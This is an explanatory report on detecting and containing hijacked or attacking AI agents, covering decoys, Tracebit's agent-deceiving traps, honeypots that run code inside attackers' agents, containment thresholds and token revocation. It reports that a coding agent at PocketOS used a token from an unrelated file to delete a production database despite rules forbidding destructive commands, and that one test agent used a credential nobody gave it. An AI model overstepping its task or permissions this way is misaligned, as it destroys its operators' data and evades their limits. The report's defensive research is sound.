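A detector that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the support agent's 20,000 daily calls produces about 7,300 false alarms a year. Ten decoys might produce two, when a curious employee or a new backup program touches one. If one real intruder a year also touches a decoy, one decoy alarm in three is genuine, while the detector's alarm about the same intruder would be among thousands of false ones.

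The intruder does have to touch a decoy, and attacking agents are likely to because an extra attempt costs them almost nothing. If an intruder tries each credential it finds with probability f, the chance that it uses at least one of m decoys is

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If three credentials are decoys, a careful person who tries one credential in five has about a 49 per cent chance of using at least one decoy, while an agent that tries nine in ten has a 99.9 per cent chance. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre recommends decoys for this reason, Help Net Security reports.

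The intruder also has to touch a decoy before it does harm. Suppose it can't tell m decoys from the one real key and tries them one at a time in random order. It will try a decoy first with probability m/(m + 1), which is 75 per cent for three decoys and 90 per cent for nine. Agents working in parallel reduce this advantage, because one may use the real key in the same second that another uses a decoy.

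### Where to put them

Fake credentials belong wherever people and programs leave real ones. The Monday intruder found an administrator's password in an old script after 45 minutes. A fake password in a neighbouring script could have raised an alarm at about that point, three days before the intruder took the customer records. Fake credentials also work well in the software that builds and releases programs. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes a free tool for this from Tracebit, a company that sells decoys. The tool puts fake cloud credentials and login keys into the build system's files, environment variables and memory, where a thief would search.

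A fake file works earlier, while the intruder is still looking around the first system. It might be a spreadsheet on the file server, named to look like a list of passwords. Backup and search programs open every file, so the company has to exclude their accounts from the alarm. The company can also put a fake credential inside the file, so that any attempt to sign in with it raises a second, stronger alarm.

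Fake cloud resources catch an intruder who is listing what a stolen account can open. The company with the support agent could create a storage folder for an invented customer, Cedar Ltd, or put a fake password in its cloud key store. An intruder who copies the whole key store at once would set off an alarm but would already have the real passwords.

Fake services are meant for a later stage, when an intruder searches the network for the next system. Amazon's MadPot network has tens of thousands of decoys on the public internet. One of them imitated an MCP server that offered cloud credentials. An agent read the descriptions of its tools and used the right one within 348 milliseconds, according to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty*. The agent tested the fake credentials within ten seconds and took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. Amazon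 has moderate confidence that the agent was autonomous, because a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and a fixed script couldn't have called them.

Amazon's decoys record almost two billion contacts a day, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). At that volume, contact with a decoy on the public internet is useful for research but is weak evidence of a break-in. A company that wants an alarm should put its fake services inside its network, where outsiders can reach them only after breaking in. It also has to isolate them, because an intruder who takes over a decoy could otherwise use it to attack real systems. NIST's standard control for decoys, described in Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys*, requires this isolation.

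### Tracebit's test of ARTEX

Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* (18 November 2026) describes 59 attacks by the ARTEX framework. Tracebit used a modified copy called AntiFox. Criminals have also used AntiFox to search real AWS accounts, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft*.

The agents started with limited permissions in a replica of a company's AWS environment, where real weaknesses let them gain more privileges or reach protected data. Besides ordinary canaries, Tracebit planted nine traps alongside these attack paths, which it calls Context Bombs and designs to mislead an agent or waste its time. One was a fake security report that labelled the resources that really were vulnerable as honeypots.

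| Model running ARTEX | Median time to first canary | Runs that reached an objective | Median time to first objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | none |

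The agents touched a canary in all 59 runs, in most cases within five minutes. In 48 runs they never reached an objective, so the alarm came first in at least 81 per cent of runs. For the other 11, the medians suggest a warning of between 11 and 46 minutes. These figures are only a rough guide, because the canary times cover all runs and the objective times cover only the runs in which the agents reached an objective.

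Much of the warning time probably comes from the Context Bombs. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), an October study of seven models, compared ordinary canaries alone with canaries plus Context Bombs. Agents reached an objective within five minutes in 41 of 71 runs with canaries alone, and in none of 70 runs with all nine Context Bombs added. With canaries alone, an alarm in the fourth or fifth minute would have come too late in many runs.

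An earlier Tracebit benchmark was more favourable to canaries. Across 951 runs, agents took an average of 14 minutes to become administrators, and a canary warned the defender first in 95.9 per cent of runs, by a median of eight minutes. Becoming an administrator is harder than reaching any one of the October study's nine objectives, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

GPT-6 Astra is the exception in the November table, with a median time to first contact of more than 12 minutes. In October, it still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs against all nine Context Bombs. Tracebit acknowledges that more capable models are harder to deceive.

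Tracebit also acknowledges its own bias, since it built the environment, chose where the decoys went and sells the product. An environment with more decoys for each real resource will produce earlier alarms, so a company with a handful of decoys in a large network shouldn't expect an alarm within five minutes.

### Tests by researchers who don't sell decoys

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a public decoy meant to detect AI attackers. In its first few weeks, the decoy recorded 800,000 hacking attempts but only six possible AI agents. Researchers now run the attacking agents themselves, which lets them compare the same attack with and without decoys.

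Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, an independent researcher's study, used a small invented records service that exposed its real key on a debugging page. In the first trials the decoys lay elsewhere on the service. The agent ignored them, read the real key and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions in three versions of the service:

| Version | Records exported | Attacker detected and blocked |
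|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Debugging page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Fake key in place of the real one | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key prevented every theft, and the decoy provided no further protection. The decoy did identify the attacker in 19 sessions, though, and a team that had only removed the page would have received no alarm. The study used one target and small models, and in the main trial the agent was told where to look.

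In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), Roh, Ryu and colleagues at Soongsil University tested decoys that also redirect the attacker. Before any attack, a language model reads a web application's source code, predicts where an attacker will strike, and plans fake pages and credentials. When a visitor uses a decoy or attacks a predicted weak point, a router sends all that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

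ARTEX compromised 20 of 40 applications without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of the runs with the defence were valid. On 20 applications that had not been used to design the defence, the number fell from 15 to none. ARTEX's attack often still worked, but only against the copy. The router identified ARTEX after a median of 27 seconds on the first set and 20 seconds on the second. Decoys and fake pages triggered fewer than half of these identifications, and attacks on predicted weak points triggered most of the rest.

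Roh and colleagues didn't test whether blocking the same visitors would have worked as well. Routing was also easy in their tests because each attacker arrived through its own connection. On a real website, the router would treat an attacker who changed address as a new visitor. The router never misclassified the harmless visitor as an attacker, but that visitor was a program that followed links, while real customers also log in, search and upload files.

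They cite two other systems from 2026 with very different results. AgentTrap placed fake pages beside the vulnerable one and reduced the attack success rate only from 95.8 to 79.2 per cent. AgentSnare led agents along a trail of clues to a fake machine, and the agents compromised none of the 15 real targets in three attempts at each. These results fit Ghifiardi's finding that an agent with a working route to its target has little reason to explore.

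### Attackers who expect decoys

Attackers already look for honeypots. NadMesh, a network of hijacked machines that searches for exposed AI services, stops attacking any target that returns no result after ten attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026). In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) found that agents can use their suspicions that a machine is a honeypot to decide where to spend more of their budget.

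*Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attacking agent called Rouxii that correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97 per cent of cases when its prompt listed what to look for, and in 19 per cent without the list. The earlier formula overestimates the chance that such an agent will touch a decoy, because it treats each decoy as an independent chance. An agent that recognises one fake will probably recognise all the others made the same way. Fake credentials should be harder to recognise than fake machines, since an intruder usually has to try a credential to learn whether it works.

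Suspicion of decoys can also help the defender. *Rouxii* (2026), which presents the agent, cites the Tularosa study of 130 professional human attackers. Those who knew only that there might be decoys made less progress, even when they couldn't identify them. Tracebit's fake security report had a similar effect on agents. Across four models, the report alone cut the number of runs that reached an objective from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40, because agents avoided real weaknesses that it labeled as honeypots. An attacker who knows about this trick could ignore such reports.

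### The company's own agents

A hijacked support agent may never touch a decoy, because it can do harm with its normal tools. Suppose the storage service holds 400 real customer folders and the decoy folder for Cedar Ltd. An agent told to copy every folder will open Cedar's, but one told to copy a single customer's log file has at most a 1 in 401 chance of choosing it at random. Even with 40 decoy folders, the chance is only about 9 per cent. The rule that compares each file with the current ticket is a much better defence against the theft from Birch.

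Agents also touch decoys when no attacker is involved. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the debugging page, used the fake key it found there instead, and lost its access. Ghifiardi counts this as a false alarm. For a company that wants to know when its agents exceed their tasks, it is closer to a correct alarm, because the agent used a credential that nobody had given it.

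The company should distinguish reading a decoy from using it. A support agent that searches the code for an error message may open a file containing a fake key as part of its job, but it has no reason to try signing in with the key. Ghifiardi recommends treating use of a decoy as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding with a reversible measure, such as the 15-minute block in these trials.

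### Decoys that act on the attacker's agent

Some decoys contain text intended to make the attacking model refuse to continue. In *New Features*, written for Tracebit, Smith (2026) reports that such text cut the share of runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 became an administrator from 93 per cent to zero. An attacker can switch to a model that rarely refuses, so Tracebit has also developed traps that don't depend on refusals.

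The security company NebuSec went further with ArtexPot, a set of seven honeypots published on 28 November 2026. They offer files and tools that run NebuSec's code when an agent handles them in the usual way. In laboratory tests, six of the honeypots ran code inside ARTEX's container, the enclosed environment where it works, in 33 of 36 runs. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) reports that the seventh succeeded in all 8 of its runs. Planted instructions addressed directly to the model failed in all 8 attempts.

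NebuSec also put ArtexPot on its public website and confirmed five sessions with real attacking agents, two of them running ARTEX, according to @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた*. NebuSec limited that version to collecting basic information and disconnecting, and warns that unauthorised hacking back is illegal in many jurisdictions. NIST notes in its control that an organisation may need legal advice before using even ordinary decoys.

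The practical objections are at least as serious. Attackers often work from other victims' machines. Mandiant, for example, found agents running in a hijacked organisation's cloud, and code sent back there would run on an innocent company's systems. The defending company's own coding agent could also open the trap. NebuSec tested only one version of ARTEX, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports more than 130 variants. A developer could also block much of the effect by handling each downloaded file in a separate container.

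Defenders can learn a lot from decoys without running anything on the attacker's side. Amazon set up decoys that looked like services for reaching language models, and ARTEX agents sent them requests containing records of the agents' own campaigns. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon used the records to notify customers who might have been affected, and disrupted the campaign on 5 November after about a month.

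### How much time a five-minute alarm leaves

In the fastest case from Google's ARTEX campaign, the attackers had deep access after 15 minutes, so an alarm at five minutes would have left ten minutes to respond. *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* (Nuth, 2026) describes another attacker who, in November 2025, went from leaked AWS credentials to full administrator access in under ten minutes. The same alarm would have left less than five. The theft from the cloud key store that Microsoft reported was over in five minutes, so the alarm would have left no time to stop it. Against GPT-6 Astra's median in the Tracebit test, a company aiming to act within 15 minutes would have less than two and a half minutes left.

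In the worked example of spread, the faster intruder holds 3 systems after 5 minutes and 15 systems after 15 minutes, so waiting for someone to approve a response would lose most of the benefit of an early alarm.

An automatic block can cut off an attacker soon after it touches a decoy. In Ghifiardi's cloud trial, the attacker's next request failed within 303 milliseconds of the attacker trying to log in to a decoy, while a legitimate user completed all 100 requests. That was a single measurement on a small test system. A company can measure its own response time by using one of its fake credentials and timing how long the account that used it keeps working.

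## Deciding when to contain before the facts are certain

A company that wants to block an account within a second after it touches a decoy has to decide beforehand how much evidence justifies the block. It can set that threshold by comparing the harm of giving an intruder more time while it waits for certainty with the harm of stopping legitimate work by acting on every alarm.

### How sure a defender has to be

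Let p be the probability that an alarm comes from a real intrusion, C the cost of stopping the affected system, and B the loss that stopping now avoids, compared with waiting. Stopping costs C whether or not the alarm is real, but avoids B only if it is. The average gain from stopping is therefore

p × B − C

which is positive when p is greater than C/B.

For the fast thief in the earlier cost example, waiting an hour after entry adds about $660,000 to the expected loss. If pausing the support agent for an hour costs $2,000 in late replies to customers, the company should pause it when the chance of a real intrusion is above 2,000/660,000, or about 0.3 per cent. Halting the production database, which all the company's products depend on, costs $400,000, so the company needs to be about 60 per cent sure that the intrusion is real.

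The rule assumes that stopping works immediately and completely, and that the company cares only about average losses. A company that a single theft could bankrupt should act at a lower probability than the rule gives. B shrinks the longer the thief has been inside. After 12 hours it is about $33,000, so pausing the agent is justified only if the probability is at least 6 per cent.

Waiting may also bring better information. Suppose an analyst can find out in ten minutes whether the alarm is real. The company then halts the database only if it has to, but a real thief gets ten more minutes, which adds about $120,000 to the expected loss. Halting at once is better only if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

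p > C/(B + C)

With B at $120,000, the threshold is about 77 per cent. At 70 per cent, the company should therefore take the ten minutes, although under the simpler rule it would halt the database immediately.

If the check takes an hour, the threshold drops to about 38 per cent. This is lower than the simpler rule's 60 per cent because a company that confirms the intrusion must halt the database anyway, so waiting saves nothing when the alarm is real. The 60 per cent figure applies when an hour's investigation would let the company use a much cheaper measure instead.

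### Why most alarms are false

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how common attacks are as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose the company now runs 20 agents like the one on its support desk, and together they complete 100,000 sessions a day. An attacker hijacks one of those sessions. The detector flags 90 per cent of hijacked sessions and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones, so on an average day it raises 0.9 real alarms and about 100 false ones. The chance that any one alarm is real is

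0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9 per cent

This is three times the threshold for pausing an agent, but far below the threshold for halting the database. One hijacking a day would be an extraordinary rate for a single company. At lower rates, even the pause stops being worthwhile:

| Hijackings | Chance that an alarm is real | Average loss avoided by an hour's pause | Is a $2,000 pause worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
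| One a day | 0.9 per cent | $5,900 | Yes |
| One a week | 0.13 per cent | $850 | No |
| One a year | 0.002 per cent | $16 | No |

The pause breaks even at roughly one hijacking every three days. Few companies know how often attackers hijack their agents, so the actual rate is probably the least reliable number in the calculation. It also changes over time. If a supplier has just reported that attackers are planting instructions in support tickets, the same alarm justifies a stronger response than it did the week before.

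Even when each pause is worthwhile, about 100 pauses a day cost $200,000 in total. Each agent would be paused for around five hours a day, and the fifth pause may leave more customers waiting than the first. Reducing false alarms would help a great deal. With one hijacking a week, cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent raises the chance that an alarm is real to about 1.3 per cent, which makes the pause worthwhile again.

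A second sign of trouble can raise the probability of a hijacking much further. With one hijacking a day, the odds that a session is hijacked are 1 to 100,000 before any alarm. The detector flags hijacked sessions 900 times as often as harmless ones, so an alarm raises the odds to 9 to 1,000. Suppose half of hijacked sessions also try to email an unknown address, while only one harmless session in 1,000 does. Such an attempt multiplies the odds by another 500, to 4.5 to 1, or a probability of about 82 per cent.

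The multiplication is valid only if the two signs are independent. A parent company that writes from a new address to ask about its subsidiary's files could trigger both, and anyone who treated the signs as independent would be far too confident.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A company can act on weak evidence if the action is cheap. The table applies the C/B rule to six responses, using invented costs and the same $660,000 expected loss from waiting an hour.

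| Response | Cost of one hour | Probability needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one tool in one session | $20 | 0.003 per cent | Software |
| Pause one agent | $2,000 | 0.3 per cent | Software |
| Revoke the agent's tokens | $10,000 | 1.5 per cent | Software if someone uses a decoy, otherwise the person on duty |
| Isolate one server | $100,000 | 15 per cent | The person on duty, with approval given in advance |
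| Halt the production database | $400,000 | 60 per cent | A named manager |
| Isolate the whole network | $2 million | More than 100 per cent | A senior executive |

Isolating the whole network costs $2 million, which is never worth spending to prevent an hour of this theft but could be worth spending to stop ransomware that is about to encrypt every server. If waiting an hour added $10 million to the expected loss, a 20 per cent chance of such an attack would be enough to justify isolation.

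Each threshold is calculated as if only one response were available, but a larger response is worthwhile only if the additional loss it prevents exceeds its extra cost. If pausing the agent prevents 95 per cent of the hour's loss, halting the database as well saves at most another $33,000, so it isn't worth $400,000 even if the intrusion is certain. The company should start with the cheapest response that would stop the suspected harm, and go further if the intruder may have another route.

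Software can safely take actions automatically if they cause little disruption, affect only one session or agent, and are easy to undo. But attackers can exploit automatic responses, and someone who discovers what makes the company pause its agents could send tickets that trigger pauses all day. The company can limit how many agents the software may pause in an hour before a person has to take over, although an attacker might then deliberately reach that limit before starting the real theft.

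More disruptive containment actions require preparation. Saul (2025), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, draws on his work leading the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers with security incidents. He describes customers who improvise containment and do more damage than the attacker. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can corrupt the records that other systems rely on, and restoring an earlier version of a model can break services that depend on the current one. Saul gives no figures for how often this happens.

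His remedy is a decision tree for each part of an AI system. Incident responders, engineers and the managers who depend on that part draw it up together. The tree lists what the part does for the business, the ways to contain it, the harm each would do to the business, and who may accept that harm. Who can approve an action depends on its effect on the business as well as on how serious the attack looks technically. For the support agent, the tree could let the person on duty revoke all four tokens at night without calling anyone, but require a phone call before halting the database.

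Many organisations haven't delegated authority in this way. Help Net Security reports on a draft briefing from the Cloud Security Alliance, based partly on a private meeting with more than 800 heads of security. The briefing lists approval chains that still need human sign-off among the hardest gaps for defenders to close. The alliance wants business leaders to decide which of these decisions they can hand to agents.

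### How long a person can take to decide

The case for automatic containment is that people may be too slow. In IT-Administrator's *KI gegen KI*, Daniel Fabian, who leads Google's red teams (staff who test the company's systems by attacking them), says an agent can reach its goal before an analyst has opened the alarm. According to MeriTalk, John Harmon of the security company Elastic cites the company's finding that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

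At an event in December, Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate said that investigating alerts and intervening by hand may be too slow to prevent data theft. Appgate is developing a kill switch that would automatically quarantine an agent when its behaviour departs from normal. For mission-critical systems, organisations could keep a person in charge so that false alarms don't cause shutdowns. John Sahlin of the contractor GDIT stressed at the same event that judging the context of an agent's activity still requires a person, as MeriTalk reports.

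Whether a person should decide depends on how long the decision takes and how much a needless stop would cost. Suppose someone uses a decoy password on the production database, and one such alarm in three is real, as in the earlier decoy example. Halting the database at once wastes $400,000 in two cases out of three, an average of about $267,000 per alarm. If a person can reliably tell within ten minutes whether the alarm is real, the delay adds only about $41,000 to the expected loss, so the person should decide.

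That advantage disappears if the decision takes more than about 74 minutes. The example assumes a thief who needs four hours on average. If AI agents cut that to one hour, the person has only about 19 minutes to decide. Florian Roth says such a decision can take an hour, which would be acceptable against the slower thief but far too long against the faster one.

The choice is easier when the response is a pause, because the company can act first and check afterwards. If software pauses the agent and a person lifts the pause after ten minutes, a false alarm costs about $330 instead of $2,000. With one hijacking a day, leaving the agent running during the check would add $1,100 to the expected loss, so the pause should come first. With one a week, it would add only about $160, so the agent should keep working while someone checks. Either way, checking 100 alarms a day would take nearly 17 hours,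 and the waits would grow whenever several alarms arrived together.

There are few measured results for automatic containment. The small decoy trials by Ghifiardi and by Roh and colleagues blocked or diverted most attackers automatically, but neither measured how much harm needless stops would do at a working company. The account lockouts that defeated most of Storm-0940's password guessing are weaker evidence, because blocking a sign-in is much easier than removing someone who is already inside.

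CISA ran tests at two critical infrastructure organisations. At one, the testers took over several workstations and gained wider control, and the security team never flagged them. At the other, the team caught and isolated the first attempt, so the testers had to continue from an assumed break-in (Bennet, 2026, *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*). The second team probably had better detection as well as a faster response, so the tests don't measure the value of speed alone.

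Because decisions are slow, Roth argues instead for "defensive minimalism", which means reducing what attackers can reach to the few capabilities people need for their jobs. Companies would have to justify keeping every open port, plugin, long-lived credential and supplier connection, and would withdraw some services altogether. He says skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, but agents are cheap enough that attackers can use them to search anyone's old websites and forgotten applications.

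The idea is much older than AI agents. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* quotes a similar argument from the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi and traces it to design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* makes a related case for refusing unauthorised requests where the data is stored, before investigators know of an attack.

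These measures spare responders from having to estimate p during an attack. A narrower storage token for the support agent, for example, prevents the theft from Birch even if no detector flags the planted ticket. But the company can't withdraw a production database that its products need, and Roth himself says that minimalism doesn't replace basics such as faster patching and offline backups. The company will still sometimes have to decide whether to shut down a working system.

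### What two early shutdowns cost

In April 2025, attackers impersonated staff to break into two large British retailers within about a week of each other. Both companies shut down some of their own systems to contain the attacks. Neither has attributed its intrusion to AI agents, so the cases are evidence about the cost of a shutdown but not about how fast agents move.

At the food and clothing retailer Marks & Spencer, the intruders entered on 17 April. The company discovered them late in the afternoon of 19 April, the Saturday of the Easter weekend, held its first crisis meeting at ten that night, and announced the attack on 22 April. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that closing systems was the right defence, but that bringing them back safely was very difficult. A colleague who gave evidence with him said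 that more than half of the systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack.

Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025) reports that M&S suspended online shopping for nearly seven weeks. Norman said each week offline cost roughly £10 million in profit. That comes to about £70 million, less than a quarter of the £300 million in lost profit that M&S expected before insurance and other recoveries.

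The final accounts are broadly consistent with that estimate. Marks & Spencer's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) reports adjusted profit before tax of £671.4 million, down from £881.1 million. The lower figure includes £100 million from insurers, without which the fall would have been about £310 million. M&S also recorded £131.3 million of incident-related costs outside adjusted profit. Other changes in the business affected profit too, so the sum of these amounts isn't an exact cost of the attack.

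Much of the damage came after the systems were running again. Operating profit from fashion, home and beauty fell from £478.0 million to £213.4 million. M&S attributes the fall to marking down excess seasonal stock because of the incident, mostly in the second half of the year. An estimate of C that counts only the hours offline would leave out such costs.

The Co-op, a food retailer owned by its members, noticed its intruders much sooner. On Friday 25 April, an attacker impersonated an employee to get that person's account reset, and began misusing it about an hour later. Security software restricted the account within minutes and alerted staff. Rob Elsey, the chief digital information officer, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that his team spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts. On the Sunday they restricted remote access.

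This didn't remove the attackers completely. The following Thursday, software inside the network tried to contact a website the attackers controlled. The Co-op's defences blocked the connection. The team stopped all communication in that zone of the network, because one harmful connection could have gone unnoticed among about 4,000 a minute. By Elsey's account, this shutdown happened on or soon after 1 May, while the Co-op's general counsel dated it to 2 May. Staff rebuilt about 40 key systems, and service returned after roughly 14 days.

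The Co-op stopped the attackers from deploying ransomware, and its shops, payments and online business kept running. But the attackers still copied personal data, and City AM's *Co-op takes £126m knock from cyber attack as boss quits* says they took data on all 6.5 million members. Restricting the first account within minutes did not prevent the theft, though it may have slowed the attack.

Co-op (2026) estimates that restricting its own systems reduced revenue by £285 million and profit by £107 million. The lost profit includes £86 million in lost margin and £21 million in one-off costs. City AM mistakenly describes those two amounts as further costs, and the £126 million in its headline is the company's total pre-tax loss for the year. Co-op's figures were unaudited, though The Grocer notes that £107 million is less than the company predicted in September 2025.

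The Co-op knew the intrusion was real by the time it closed the zone, so p was close to 1. Under the C/B rule, the shutdown was worthwhile if it prevented more than £107 million in losses. M&S shut down systems too, so its £300 million loss includes the cost of its own containment and isn't a sound estimate of what the Co-op avoided. Neither case shows what happens to a similar retailer that keeps everything running.

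Other differences between the companies could explain their losses, even if early detection had no effect. M&S sold a third of its clothing and home goods online, and its older systems were closely connected. The Co-op had separated its payments and online business from the zone under attack. The two loss figures come from different accounting methods, and the witnesses had reason to defend decisions they had helped make. To measure the value of an early shutdown, researchers would need to compare many companies that attackers had penetrated to a similar depth, including some that chose to wait.

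The cases suggest ways to make a shutdown cheaper. The Co-op had divided its network beforehand, so it could close one zone and keep its shops open. Its board had also rehearsed this kind of attack. Nick Folland, M&S's general counsel, advised other companies to be ready to run on pen and paper. If such a fallback cuts the cost of halting a company's database from $400,000 to $200,000, the company can justify the shutdown at a probability of about 30 per cent instead of 60.

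## Cutting off an agent and restoring what it touched

Marks & Spencer found it harder to restore its systems than to shut them down, and the same is likely to be true of an AI agent. Software can pause an agent in a second, but it can take hours or days to make sure that nobody can still use the agent's access and that the agent won't repeat the same actions after a restart. How long this takes depends largely on what the company prepared beforehand.

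### What has to exist before the alarm

A company that runs agents needs:

- a separate identity for each agent, so that staff can disable the support agent without stopping any other and can tell the agents apart in the logs;
- short-lived tokens, so that a stolen copy soon stops working even if nobody revokes it;
- a list of everything each agent can use, including keys it could find in files;
- a stop procedure that staff have tried on a running agent;
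- backups that none of the agent's credentials can change or delete.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design for agents on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. The design gives each agent its own account and uses tokens that expire quickly and each work with only one service. When an agent acts for a user, it also presents that user's authority, so it can't do anything the user couldn't. With this design, a support agent working on Alder's ticket couldn't have opened Birch's folder.

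These preparations can fail without anyone noticing. A developer may save a new token in a settings file and forget to list it. Comparing the list with each service's record of active tokens will reveal the omission. To test the backups, staff can try to delete a dummy backup using the agent's own tokens.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The company's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

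The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, where developers test changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single request to Railway, which hosted the database. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed deletions across the whole account. The agent exceeded its task with no attacker involved.

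The volume's own backups also seemed to be gone, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

An alarm would not have helped. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, inside the 15-minute limit suggested earlier, but the deletion had long finished by then. Written instructions didn't help either, since the agent's rules already prohibited running destructive commands unless a user asked for them.

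The data survived because Railway kept off-site disaster backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. For more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. With a practice restore, both companies would have known in advance.

Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but deletion requests from software took effect at once. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), Railway staff explained the same gap to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the delay now applies to deletions from both the dashboard and software. A customer alerted within those 48 hours could therefore still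 undo the deletion.

The two companies disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane says Railway's tokens had no limits by environment or operation. Abdelwahab says customers could limit a token to one environment of one project, but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the deletion.

### The containment steps in order

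When harm can still be prevented, the company's staff or software should generally take these six steps in order. The previous section covered who may authorise them.

| Step | Reason for its place | How it can fail | What reveals the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Block further actions | It takes less than a second, is easy to undo, and prevents the next tool call | A script the agent started earlier keeps running | Service logs show requests after the block |
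| 2. Revoke tokens and sessions | It stops anyone using a copy of a token elsewhere | A service keeps accepting the old token | A test request with that token succeeds |
| 3. Cut outbound connections | It stops data leaving, even through a token missing from the list | A destination on the approved list still receives data | Network records show traffic after the cut |
| 4. Isolate the host | It protects neighbouring systems from anything else on the machine | Another copy of the agent runs on a different host | The agent's identity appears in that host's records |
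| 5. Preserve evidence | The harm has stopped, and nobody has yet deleted or restarted anything | A shutdown erases memory and temporary files | The saved copy lacks the run under investigation |
| 6. Search for what the agent left behind | Investigators need the evidence to know where to look | Planted text survives in different words | The behaviour returns in a test run |

Step 1 should also freeze the agent's work queue, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend. Otherwise another copy of the support agent could pick up the planted ticket. They also advise making the procedure safe to run twice, since the first attempt may fail halfway, and never requiring the agent to finish a risky action before it stops.

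The order of these steps can change with the harm. If a program on the host is already encrypting files, the team should isolate the host first, but it must leave a path open to the log store. Otherwise, isolation could cut off the records needed to check whether the other steps worked.

### Why ending the process is not enough

Ending the agent's process stops one running copy, but Kubernetes or a similar system may restart it. Emails it has scheduled will still go out, and anyone who has copied its tokens can keep using them.

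Revoking the tokens may not take effect immediately either. Many services accept an access token if its signature is valid and it hasn't expired, without checking with the system that issued it. That system often issues a refresh token too, which the agent's software exchanges for new access tokens. Revoking the refresh token prevents renewal but can leave the current access token working until it expires.

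Access tokens from Entra, Microsoft's identity system, last one hour by default, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*. *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) puts the wait for expiry at 60 or 90 minutes. Azure DevOps, Microsoft's software development service, may take up to an hour to react after staff delete a user's account, according to the Azure DevOps version of *Continuous access evaluation*.

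If a token lasts one hour and is equally likely to be stolen at any point, it has an average of 30 minutes left when it is stolen. At 400 files a minute, the rate in the first example, a thief could read 12,000 files in that time.

With Microsoft's continuous access evaluation, Entra and the services that accept its tokens exchange messages about events such as an account being disabled. A service can then refuse a token that is still formally valid, as Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes. The messages usually arrive almost at once, but Petri's *Understanding and Exploring Continuous Access Evaluation for Azure Active Directory*, which describes a preview version, reports Microsoft's warning that some could take up to 15 minutes.

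With this system, Microsoft also lets tokens last up to 28 hours, which it says makes applications more stable without weakening security. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) questions whether longer lifetimes are a good thing, because not every application supports the faster revocation. If a revocation message never arrived, a stolen 28-hour token could stay useful for most of a day or more.

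These figures describe one provider, so a company has to measure the delay at each service its agents use. It can issue a test token, revoke it, and send a harmless request every ten seconds until the service refuses one.

Some services look up an account's permissions on every request, so removing an agent's permissions takes effect even if its token is still valid. Podala Narasimha uses a similar check in Kubernetes, where the central server applies its rules for agents to every request, including requests made with a stolen token.

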